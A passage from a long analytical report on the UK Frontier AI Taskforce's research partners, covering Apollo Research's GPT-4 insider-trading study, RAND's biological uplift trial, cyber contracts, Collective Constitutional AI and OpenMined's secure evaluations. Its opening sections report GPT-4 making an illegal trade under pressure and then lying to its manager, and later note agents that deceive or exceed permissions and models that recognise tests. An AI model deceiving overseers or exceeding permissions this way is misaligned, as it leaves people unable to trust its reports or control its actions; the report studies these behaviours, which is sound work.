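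*An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) described the version that Apollo released as a video. GPT-4 played "Alpha", which managed investments for a fictional company called WhiteStone. A user told Alpha that the company had done badly for several quarters and needed a turnaround. The user then told it about a surprise merger that would probably raise a share price sharply, but cautioned that WhiteStone's managers would not want Alpha to trade on the news. Using confidential information of this kind to buy or sell shares is insider trading, which is a crime in the UK.

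GPT-4 at first declined to trade because of the risk. The user then applied more pressure, saying that the merger announcement was hours away and that an industry downturn could finish the company. The last message ended with "We're all counting on you". GPT-4 then wrote that the risk of doing nothing seemed greater than the risk of insider trading, and bought the shares. It told its manager, "Amy", that it had relied on market information and internal discussions. When she asked directly, it denied having known about the merger.

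Nobody had told GPT-4 to lie, but in some runs it first wrote out a plan to mention only public market data and leave out the tip. Apollo therefore called the behaviour strategic deception rather than "hallucination", the usual term for a chatbot's false statements that serve no purpose.

Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo measured how common the behaviour was, which a single film cannot show. They sampled 300 responses to the main version of the scenario, then changed the instructions and the pressure. DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-4 Wouldn’t Lie to Me . . . Would It?* summarised their technical report.

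| Version of the scenario | How often GPT-4 made the illegal trade | How often it hid the reason after trading |
|---|---|---|
| Main version, with pressure | About 75% | About 78% |
| Instructions discouraged illegal trades | About 8% | About 95% |
| No email about the firm's poor performance | 10% | 61% |
| All pressure removed | Never | No trades to hide |

In the main version, when the researchers questioned GPT-4 after it had hidden its reason, it denied knowing of the merger about 88% of the time. Multiplying the three rates suggests that it traded, hid the reason and then lied in roughly half of all runs.

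In the row about discouraging illegal trades, GPT-4 broke the explicit instruction so rarely that hidden trades fell from nearly 60% of runs to less than 8%, although it was more likely to hide its reason when it did break it. A clear instruction helped a great deal but did not solve the problem, since an investment firm could not accept a trader who secretly broke the law even one time in thirteen.

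### What the artificial setting could show

The most obvious weakness, which DeepLearning.AI pointed out, is that Apollo tested only one scenario. The rates in the table apply to this invented firm and its emails, and do not estimate how often GPT-4 deceived people in ordinary use. The researchers also wrote part of the history themselves. The prompt supplied reasons for the model's simulated actions before showing them, and some of those reasons favoured accepting a risk, so the model may well have continued in the same direction.

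DeepLearning.AI also suggested that the result should not be very surprising, because language models learn to predict what people write, and people under pressure sometimes cut corners and cover it up. This is a plausible explanation of why GPT-4 lied, but it would not help a manager who received a false report. It does weaken any claim that the model had a lasting wish to deceive, as does the fact that GPT-4 never made the trade when the researchers removed all the pressure.

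Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, was himself careful about this. He told the BBC that models would not act this way in most situations, and that he found it "a little bit soothing" that his team had needed to look for such a scenario. He described the behaviour as "more of an accident" than a plot. Apollo was less cautious in its written announcement, *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023), which said the behaviour occurred "consistently", while Hobbhahn told the BBC it was "not consistent or strategic in any sense". Both statements can be true if GPT-4 behaved similarly whenever Apollo repeated the scenario but did not pursue deception across different situations. A delegate who saw only the demonstration could easily have missed this distinction.

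Apollo also concluded that increasingly capable AI systems which deceive their overseers could lead to loss of human control. The study supports only the first step of that argument, by showing that a model trained to be helpful and honest could deceive someone without being instructed to. It did not show that GPT-4 could have used deception to escape control, and Hobbhahn said that current models could not deceive people "in any meaningful way".

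Later evidence has supported the warning more than the method. According to its progress report, METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment when it assessed the risk from companies' agents in 2026. It relied more on incidents in real use and on cheating in its own tests. These showed that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it. This is quite similar to what GPT-4 did for its imaginary employer. METR knew of no case outside an artificial scenario in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

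Hobbhahn had earlier spoken of accidents, but in June 2025 he told Fortune (2025) that newer models showed "a very strategic kind of deception" and that his organisation was not making anything up. Michael Chen of METR called it an open question whether more capable models would tend towards honesty or deception.

Staged tests have also become harder to interpret. In March 2025, Apollo reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised when researchers were testing its alignment. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or may do what the scenario seems to call for. The 2023 study does not show whether GPT-4 treated WhiteStone as real.

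### How much of the study was the Taskforce's

Apollo Research would probably have studied deception without the Taskforce. It wrote that its evaluations team had worked on the subject since the organisation began, and that the results shown at the summit came from that work. It was also trying to influence the government before it became a partner. On 4 October it published a set of recommendations, *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023). A week later, it announced in *Recommendations For The Next Stages Of The Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) that it had recently shared two policy recommendations.

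The Taskforce had some part in the project, though. It was already working with Apollo when it announced the partnership, and it wrote in the same report that the summit demonstrations would present the first results of a research programme developed with its partners. It may have helped choose the scenario, or only asked for a demonstration that would fit into ten minutes. Neither organisation published an agreement or said that the government had paid for the study. Most likely, Apollo supplied the idea and the experiment, while the summit determined when the study appeared and who saw it first.

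The audience was valuable to Apollo, which could otherwise have expected to reach mostly other researchers. The AI Safety Institute later said the summit opened with the Taskforce's demonstrations to ground the discussion in evidence. Ministers told Parliament on 9 November that delegates had recognised loss of control as a particularly pressing danger, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 9th November 2023*. They credited both the demonstrations and the government's discussion paper for this, so it is unclear how much difference the trading study made.

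The demonstration would have been better evidence if delegates had also heard that GPT-4 never made the trade without pressure, but the published accounts do not show whether they did. Apollo shared the findings with OpenAI, and Hobbhahn did not think they surprised the company.

### Redwood Research

Redwood is the hardest of the three to assess. It studies the dangers of AI systems whose aims may differ from their developers'. ARC Evals and Apollo worked on similar subjects, so the Taskforce had an obvious reason to talk to Redwood.

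The Taskforce at first committed only to "engaging with" Redwood, and later listed it as a partner without explaining what had changed. Neither progress report names a study, test or demonstration by Redwood, and no output from its work for the Taskforce is public. Redwood may have given advice in private, which would fit the word "engaging" better than a research contract would.

Redwood could also have influenced the Taskforce through former staff who brought their methods and opinions with them. The Taskforce reported in September that its research team included people with experience at Redwood, but it did not name them or describe their work.

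In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had together spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour, and had found several new weaknesses. Hogarth wanted this sort of independent check in 2023, but this one was not done for the Taskforce.

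## Partners' work on biological and cyber misuse

RAND, Gryphon Scientific, Trail of Bits, Faculty and Advai worked on the risk of people using AI to do harm. RAND published a detailed account of its main experiment. DSIT disclosed what it agreed to pay the other four partners, but no results from their work for the Taskforce appear to be public.

### Measuring uplift

To measure uplift, researchers give the same task to people with and without an AI model and compare how well they do. Both groups can usually search the internet. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so any difference in skill between the groups is due to chance. If the task is to write a plan, expert judges score the plans, preferably without knowing which group wrote them.

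Luck strongly affects the results when the groups are small. In an invented example, eight teams write plans, and judges score each plan from 1 to 9. The four teams with only the internet score 3, 4, 5 and 6, an average of 4.5. The four teams that also have a model score 4, 5, 6 and 7, an average of 5.5, so the model seems to have added a full point.

If the model made no difference to any team's score, the group with the model would still finish at least one point ahead in 16 of the 70 ways (23%) to divide eight teams into two groups of four, because it happened to contain stronger teams. That is too often for the result to be good evidence of uplift. With 20 teams in each group and the same spread of scores, such a lead would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

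Small studies can also give false reassurance. If the model added a point, a study of eight teams could easily miss it because the stronger teams happened to be in the other group.

### RAND's red-team study

In September 2023, the Taskforce announced that it would engage with RAND and named two researchers there, Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton. Mouton was leading a study of whether language models could help people plan a biological attack. RAND published an interim report in October and the final one in January 2024. It designed the experiment to include a comparison with web search, which officials had found missing from earlier studies.

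The main comparison in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) involved 12 teams of three researchers who played the attackers. RAND wrote four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company, and gave each scenario to three teams. One team could use only the internet, while the other two also had one of two language models, labelled LLM A and LLM B. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with a limit of 80 hours per member. RAND suggested that every team include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with LLM experience.

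Three extra teams also had access to a model. Two had relevant operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs. The third was highly experienced with LLMs but had no background in biology or operations.

Four biology experts and four security experts scored each plan's biological and operational feasibility from 1 (wholly unworkable) to 9 (no apparent flaws). RAND then calculated a "viability" score by taking the geometric mean of the two scores, which is the square root of their product. A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for operations would therefore get 3, whereas the ordinary average would be 5. The lower figure is more realistic because an attack fails if either part of the plan fails.

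Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the plans written with and without a model. AI CERTs, a company that offers AI training, reported that teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. Teams with LLM A did slightly better than those with only the internet, and teams with LLM B did slightly worse, but chance could explain both results. The models gave some troubling answers, though these mostly repeated information anyone could find online. The news site DailyAI reported that no team produced a workable plan.

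RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models available in summer 2023. The low quality of the plans supports this, but the comparison between teams is weaker evidence. If the p-value came from an ordinary comparison of averages, the margin of error was roughly one point either way, so the models could have improved the plans by up to three-quarters of a point without the study detecting it. RAND thought that differences between the teams' skills and approaches probably mattered much more than access to a model, and it wanted future studies to use more teams and more models.

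AI CERTs reported that the extra team of LLM specialists scored highest. There was only one such team, so the result may have been luck, but it fits Hogarth's view that testing models takes specialist skill.

The result is also relevant to the complaint that Open Philanthropy's money tied the Taskforce's partners to the funder's fears about AI. RAND had taken that money and still published a finding that made one of those fears look less urgent. A contributor to an effective altruism forum who had passed on earlier warnings thought it important to publicise the negative result too. The contributor's post, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, also points out the differences between teams.

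The Taskforce probably did not commission Mouton's study. RAND presented it as a contribution to a wider debate about AI regulation and cited an American executive order, but did not mention the Taskforce, when explaining why the research was needed. The study used models from summer 2023, which also suggests that it was under way, or at least planned, before the Taskforce announced its partners. It was more likely a reason for the Taskforce to approach RAND than a result of the partnership.

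RAND did the research without classified information or security clearances. This showed that outsiders could do useful work in a field where the government thought its access to secrets gave it an advantage. A government team, however, could have compared the plans with what it knew about real attackers.

The method was too slow to keep up with new models. The 12 main teams could spend up to 2,880 hours on their plans, and the final report appeared about half a year after the models the teams used were current. A standard set of questions would be much quicker to repeat, but RAND argued that too much standardisation would prepare governments only for attacks they had already imagined. A government could run quick, standard tests on every new model and save the long exercises for those that do unusually well.

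### Later tests of biological uplift

RAND has since tried to make some testing quicker. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, used software to grade a model's instructions for common laboratory procedures. They found that the model could give relevant instructions, but said they needed to study the software's accuracy more rigorously before drawing firm conclusions about how well it worked.

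Later models also contained much more biological knowledge than those of 2023. OpenAI's o3 ranked in the 94th percentile among expert virologists, according to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a wiki page that summarises research. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, because of concerns about biological misuse. RAND's finding is therefore not safe reassurance about today's models.

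A high examination score does not measure uplift, because someone may receive a correct answer but lack the practical skill to carry it out in a laboratory. A model that gets some questions wrong might also help a beginner a lot by explaining why an experiment failed. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024), in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, described an attempt to study practical help directly. Since July 2024, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had been assessing how well GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, could assist people with standard laboratory tasks.

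The AI Safety Institute commissioned a more direct test in August 2024. *Human Uplift Studies* (2024), DSIT's notice of the £210,281 contract, describes a randomised trial that Imperial College would develop and run with the institute. People with different levels of expertise would do a biology task in a laboratory with help from Google search, a leading language model or a human expert.

This design improves on RAND's because participants have to do the work instead of describing it, and because the comparison with a human expert shows how large the model's effect is. If people with the model did slightly better than those with Google but far worse than those with an expert, the model would be useful but could not replace training. RAND's study could not have shown this. However, the trial would reveal less about other parts of an attack, such as organising people and avoiding detection,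 which RAND's judges did consider.

### Gryphon Scientific

Gryphon's stated task was about how language models might speed up the life sciences, and it could have covered benefits, dangers or both. Gryphon had already advised the US government and others in the Middle East and North Africa, according to IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023).

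Gryphon Scientific's other work that year was clearly about danger. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told a forum organised by US Senator Chuck Schumer that the company had been working with developers of leading language models since February, red-teaming their models, developing evaluations, running controlled experiments and helping with biosecurity policies.

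That experience was directly relevant to the Taskforce, but it also meant that Gryphon was advising a government on the products of an industry it worked with. Former OpenAI staff had the same conflict, but Gryphon's links to developers were current. The seriousness of Gryphon's conflict depends on which models it studied for the Taskforce and whether it had helped test them before, neither of which is public.

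### Trail of Bits and cyberattacks

Trail of Bits had the largest role of the four companies, judging by the money. DSIT hired it to develop "structured foundation evaluations around cyber capabilities", which suggests a set of repeatable tests of how well foundation models could help with cyberattacks.

The work began weeks before 7 September 2023, when the Frontier AI Taskforce announced that it was "kicking off" a collaboration with the company. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's online list of public contracts, lists a first contract that ran from 24 July to 21 August and a second that began on 4 September and lasted two weeks. These dates are further evidence that the advisory board did not shape the first partnerships.

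The third and largest contract ran until 30 October, two days before the summit. Its title in DSIT's notice, *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), was broader than the description of the work. Testing whether a model can find a flaw in a program is only part of assessing what would happen if criminals and hostile states around the world had such models. That assessment also requires judgements about who the attackers are, what they can already do and how well their targets can defend themselves. The notice does not explain how the company would make those judgements.

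The company's tests may have contributed to the summit demonstrations. Misuse was one of the four subjects and the dates fit, but the Taskforce did not say who supplied the material for the misuse demonstration.

### Heidy Khlaaf's approach and her later criticism

Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work at Trail of Bits, had a different professional background from most of the Taskforce's partners. She specialised in checking software for safety-critical systems, such as aircraft and nuclear power stations, where a fault can kill people. Engineers in that field start with the whole system and the conditions in which people will use it. They list the ways it could cause harm, set a maximum acceptable likelihood for each failure, and collect evidence that the system stays within those limits.

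A test for dangerous capabilities starts with the AI model. If a hospital wanted to use a model to write software, a capability tester would try to get it to write a computer virus. A safety engineer would ask what could happen if the model made an ordinary mistake in code for medical equipment, and whether staff would notice before it harmed a patient, because a model that cannot write a virus could still be much too unreliable for the hospital.

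The engineer's method is harder to apply to a chatbot that people use for thousands of purposes. In a March 2023 paper for Trail of Bits, Khlaaf suggested borrowing from automated driving, where developers define the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to operate and assess its safety within them. It is unclear how far she could use this approach for the Taskforce, since the contracts called for tests of cyber capabilities.

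Khlaaf later joined the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and became a critic of the kind of testing that governments had adopted. With Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, she argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that debate about AI and national security focused too much on hypothetical help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. They thought this distracted from the military's existing use of AI for surveillance and choosing targets. The following year, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West accused AI companies and safety organisations of replacing established safety methods with vague alternatives that allowed lower standards.

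A capability test that finds a dangerous ability still gives a useful warning when nobody can calculate the probability of an attack. Engineers can often estimate how frequently a component will fail, but attacks are harder to predict because attackers choose the weakness that suits them and change tactics when an attempt fails. Developers also cannot list every use of a general-purpose model in advance.

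Khlaaf's criticism is therefore strongest when a company or government treats a capability test as proof that a system is safe enough to use, and less convincing as an argument against testing for biological or cyber misuse at all. RAND's results gave some support to the view that biological uplift was still hypothetical in 2023, but models' knowledge of biology has since increased, which makes uplift harder to dismiss. Her point about military uses holds either way, because testing chatbots for help with weapons doesn't check the systems that armed forces already use.

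### Faculty and Advai

The government said in October that its new contracts would examine how AI could improve people's abilities in specialised fields and whether current safeguards were adequate. The two questions are linked because a model that reliably refuses to explain how to do something harmful gives a criminal little uplift, but the criminal can use much more of what it knows if a simple jailbreak gets round the refusal. RAND allowed for jailbreaks by giving its teams a short guide to AI assistants that included jailbreak techniques.

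Faculty's focus on novice attackers was sensible, because a model might let a beginner attempt something previously out of reach, whereas it may only save an expert some time. Faculty does not appear to have published its findings, and the government described the work only briefly, without identifying the harmful tasks Faculty studied or saying whether people took part in experiments.

Advai, which was to study the models' weaknesses, had grown out of contracts with the Ministry of Defence. Carruthers said it used its own technology to stress AI systems and find the point where they stopped working reliably. The announcement gives no results and does not name the models Advai would test.

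Better safeguards would solve only part of the problem the two companies were studying. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot stop them. In 2026, the AI Security Institute found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cyber tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A company that keeps its best model behind strong safeguards may therefore delay misuse by only a few months.

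### What DSIT paid

Public records give values for four of the eleven partners. The table shows the contracts that started in 2023.

| Partner | Value | Dates of work |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | £658,800 in three contracts | 24 July to 30 October, with a two-week gap |
| Faculty | £487,325 | 5 September to 3 November |
| Advai | £122,870 | 25 September to 20 November |
| Gryphon Scientific | £52,776 | 21 September to 20 November |
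| ARC Evals, Apollo Research and OpenMined | No award notice appears to be public | Not known |
| RAND, Redwood Research, Center for AI Safety and Collective Intelligence Project | No figure in the Taskforce's progress reports | Not known |

The other seven may have been paid even though the figures for them are missing. A grant would not normally produce a contract notice, and the government may have paid for the secondments from the Collective Intelligence Project through its staff budget. But some partners may well have helped for free, since several had their own funding and wanted to influence the government.

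The known contracts came to about £1.32 million, a little over 1% of the Taskforce's initial £100 million. About half of this went on cyber evaluations. All of it went to commercial companies rather than the non-profits whose links to effective altruism worried critics. A list of the Taskforce's partners might therefore overstate the non-profits' share of its spending. Unpaid advisers can still have a lot of influence, so the contracts do not settle who shaped the Taskforce's thinking.

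The companies also had more time than the October announcement implied. Contracts Finder lists Faculty's contract as starting on 5 September, two days before Hogarth published a list of partners that did not include the company. It lists Advai's and Gryphon's as starting later that month. Their contracts continued for more than two weeks after the summit, so the delegates may have seen only preliminary findings, if any.

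DSIT made most of these awards without competition. It justified the largest Trail of Bits contract by saying that, for technical reasons, no other company could supply the service. The notices for Faculty and Advai referred to each company's "unique capability" but did not describe it. The listing in *AI Safety Research Services* (2023), from BEIS, an earlier business department, shows that DSIT did attach a redacted copy of Faculty's contract to its notice.

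Some of these claims may have been true, because few companies had tested frontier models and the summit left little time to look for others. But the claims are hard to assess when the department does not name the special skill. The award to Faculty needed a particularly clear explanation because Hogarth had held a stake in the company, although there is no evidence that he broke his promise to stay out of such decisions.

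Faculty and Gryphon both received larger contracts after the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Faculty's was worth £1,054,475 for three months from January 2024, according to Contracts Finder (2024). It covered jailbreaks, models that handle images as well as text, and "spear-phishing", in which a fraudster tailors a deceptive message to a particular person. It also covered "bio data obfuscation", a term the notice did not explain.

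Gryphon's new contract also began in January, and an extension raised its value to £392,487 (Contracts Finder, 2024). This was more than seven times what DSIT had agreed to pay the company in 2023. The department again said nobody else could do the work, according to Find a Tender, another government procurement site. The larger contracts suggest that officials found the first ones useful, though they may also have wanted to avoid the delay of finding new suppliers.

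The institute was already using other companies for similar work by then. It hired Pattern Labs for cyber evaluations under a contract that rose to £293,151 (Contracts Finder, 2024). DSIT (2024) also agreed to pay FutureHouse, an American organisation, £235,084 for biology tests in which models could use software tools, and again claimed that only one supplier was suitable. These tests may have required different skills from those of Trail of Bits and Gryphon, but the new contracts show that the government could find expertise beyond its original partners within months. By August 2024 it could also attract some competition, since two organisations bid for the laboratory trial that Imperial won.

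## Partners' work on social effects, public input and research access

The Taskforce also chose three partners whose work was not mainly about dangerous capabilities. The Collective Intelligence Project studied how AI affects society and how the public could have a say in it. OpenMined wrote software that lets outsiders study a model or dataset without receiving a copy. The Center for AI Safety was to bring in more scientists. Of the three, only the Collective Intelligence Project's task dealt directly with the everyday harms that worried Baroness Harding and other critics.

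### The secondment of Siddarth and Huang

Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, joined the Taskforce on secondment to help develop "social evaluations". The Taskforce did not define the term, but the UK government indicated what it might include in its November 2023 plan for the AI Safety Institute, which listed psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased answers and damage to trust in institutions.

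The two founders knew the AI companies well. Huang had worked on language models at DeepMind. Their organisation was also working with OpenAI on "alignment assemblies", which collect the public's views on how AI should behave (Andresen, 2023, *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*). Like ARC Evals and Gryphon, the partner closest to civil society therefore had working ties to companies whose models the Taskforce would test.

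### A chatbot constitution written with public input

Siddarth and Huang's best-documented project from that autumn was with another of those companies, Anthropic. Anthropic trains its Claude models with Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles, the "constitution", guides the model's behaviour. The company's employees had put together the original list, partly from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a blog post Anthropic published on 17 October, describes an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans supplied the principles instead.

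The Taskforce mentioned the project in its second progress report as an example of recent research by its staff and partners. It did not claim to have commissioned the work, and there is no sign that it did.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues used a survey company to recruit 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not let them balance the sample by race. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in earlier trials had submitted confused or irrelevant statements.

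This filter made the exercise easier to run but less representative. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter probably excluded a large part of the public, including people who have never discussed AI but may still lose a job or a benefit payment because of it.

The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

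The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the statements without Anthropic's involvement. It removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or impossible to put into practice, which left 275. One rejected statement would have barred people with criminal records from using AI. The project had set its criteria beforehand, but removing about three-quarters of the submissions still gave moderators considerable influence over the result.

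To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers looked for agreement across different kinds of people. Polis sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement received a score:

Score = (share of Group A that agreed) × (share of Group B that agreed)

Suppose 95% of Group A and 50% of Group B agree with a statement. Its score is 0.95 × 0.50, or about 0.48. If 86% of each group agrees, the score is about 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would qualify. In a simple vote, the first would have had support from about 79% of participants, because Group A was nearly twice as large as Group B.

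The researchers set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would have 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They combined similar statements and rewrote each as an instruction to choose one response over another. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Anthropic then trained one model with the public's constitution and another with its own, and kept everything else the same. For each of a large set of prompts, a separate AI model compared two possible responses and picked the one that better fitted a principle from the constitution. Anthropic used these choices to train a scoring system, which rewarded the chatbot for the preferred kind of response. The first attempts gave so much weight to harmlessness that one model answered "hey" with an apology for its previous behaviour, so Anthropic reduced that weight.

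### What changed in the model

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on balanced, objective information and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's contained more behaviour to avoid.

The resulting models were very similar in most respects. The table shows the scores that Huang and colleagues reported. For the last two rows, people talked to two models at once and chose the better response. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Instant 1.2, is set at zero in those rows.

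| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

In the blog post, Anthropic reported no significant difference in harmlessness, but the later paper called the gap "only just" significant. The 22-point gap is small either way, since it means people would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. The paper's table also labels these figures "harmfulness", which would reverse their meaning.

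The clearest improvement was on a test of social stereotypes, which checks whether a model relies on prejudice when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability, where the public's interest in accessibility may have helped. It was also more willing to answer factual questions that sound controversial. When asked whether the Moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

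On opinion surveys, the model that followed the public's rules gave answers slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers thought this was because it declined to give opinions more often. Many participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which need not share their views.

### How much the public decided

The selection method worked best where people already agreed. It excluded one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither had enough support in both groups. Leaving them out avoided imposing one side's view but left the model without guidance on the kind of dispute that is hardest to settle.

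*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cautions that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring system reduced this danger by giving the smaller group a near veto, but it did little for minorities within either group. If disabled people had made up 5% of each group, a statement they all rejected could still have passed easily.

It is also unclear how closely the model followed its new rules. The researchers had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle. Anthropic trained both models on the same prompts, which it later called "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts.

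The experiment showed that a company could turn the public's views into training instructions without making its model noticeably less capable, but not that a government could do this alone. Anthropic's staff doubted that even they could have trained the models without help from the method's inventors.

### Social evaluations inside government

No published evaluation lists Siddarth or Huang as a contributor on behalf of the Taskforce. The closest match is the set of bias tests shown at the Bletchley summit, when both were listed among the partners' staff. AI Safety Institute (2024) described these tests in February 2024 as its own work.

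In one paper, researchers repeated an earlier study of image generators with newer models. The image quality had improved, but the stereotypes remained. When asked for "a poor white person", some models still mostly produced images of people who were not white.

For the other test, the team invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend careers as if it were their friend. The team varied only the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%.

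This design was good because it measured how bias might affect someone's future income, which many tests of offensive language do not. But the institute published detailed figures for only one teenager, who may have been an unusually striking case. It also said that the summit demonstrations were meant to illustrate risks and were not robust research.

Huang probably had some part in this work. On her website, she says she was on the institute's founding team and helped start its Societal Impacts team. The government's plan for the institute also mentioned platforms for public input into training models and assessing risks, an idea that closely resembles the work she and Siddarth had just done with Anthropic. The plan did not credit them, and the institute does not appear to have built such a platform.

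Huang later joined Anthropic's Societal Impacts team and remained an adviser to the Collective Intelligence Project, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Saffron Huang*. Siddarth stayed with the project as its executive director. Rumman Chowdhury's time at the AI Safety Institute was also short, and by February 2024 Hogarth had agreed to "find other ways of collaborating" with her. Three of the people best placed to broaden the institute's work therefore had only brief or temporary roles in it.

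Work on social effects lasted longer. *Update from UK Gov's AI Safety Institute* (Ududec, 2024) listed societal impacts first among the institute's early evaluations. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias and misinformation had previously been part of its focus (Fortune, 2025), and the career advice test was part of the work on bias that the government dropped. The institute still studies how AI might influence people's views and how society can adapt to it.

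### OpenMined and the problem of access

OpenMined's work could help with almost any kind of test. Suppose a government wants to test a company's unreleased model with secret questions about biological weapons. If it sends the questions through the company's normal interface, the company can read them. They might then end up in the training data for a later model, which would score well because it had been trained on the questions. If the company hands over the model instead, it risks losing one of its most valuable assets.

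*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions.

OpenMined's software, PySyft, deals with a simpler version of the problem, in which only one side has information to keep private. The case study *OpenMined*, on the UK government's website, explains the method. A company puts its data on a server that it controls and gives the researcher fake data with the same structure. The researcher uses the fake data to write and check a program, then submits it. If the company approves, the program runs on the real data and the researcher receives only the results. Mathematical limits prevent the results from revealing much about any one person.

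Before the Taskforce chose it, OpenMined had worked on research access with the Christchurch Call, a group of governments and technology companies formed after a terrorist live-streamed his attack on two mosques in New Zealand in 2019. Four outside researchers used OpenMined's PySyft software to study how LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion recommend content. This was evidence that OpenMined could help outsiders study social harms, although each company still decided which programs could run.

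Testing a secret model with secret questions requires protection for both sides. OpenMined uses a secure enclave, a protected environment on a computer chip that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the software it agreed to before sending in its model or questions. The enclave then runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

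### The pilot with the institute and Anthropic

OpenMined tested this arrangement in 2024 with staff from the AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test as a rehearsal with harmless substitutes. GPT-2, an old and freely available language model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions replaced the institute's confidential data.

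The participants, all on one call, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the test. Computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The participants spent the rest agreeing on what the program should do, the part OpenMined most wanted to study. Some found the technical checks hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure site.

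The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the procedure together, but it could not show whether either would trust the system with real secrets. A five-row test also gives little evidence of how the system would handle a large model spread across many chips. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes OpenMined's infrastructure as "deployed" with the institute and Anthropic, which makes the pilot sound more advanced than it was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is more cautious and says the technique must become much more efficient before it will work for frontier models.

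The first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect came in August 2026 and did not involve the UK institute. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside testers, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute, had used private questions to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google DeepMind's smaller models. Neither Google nor the testers could see the other's confidential material.

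The enclave's guarantee holds unless the company running the computers and the maker of the chips work together to break it. Google supplied both the model and the computers in this test, so the testers still depended heavily on the chip makers. Even so, this is much better than sending Google the questions and relying on a promise not to keep them.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the British pilot did not protect any real confidential material, but says it produced useful feedback on what was missing. In March 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to research secure evaluations with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

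The Taskforce's choice of OpenMined now looks far-sighted, although the practical benefits came too late for the Taskforce's own work. The partnership also did less than it could have to widen the programme. A charity could use the same technology to check a company's recruitment software for discrimination, but the institute's pilot was a trial run for testing models on biology, which was already a priority.

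### The Center for AI Safety and the extinction statement

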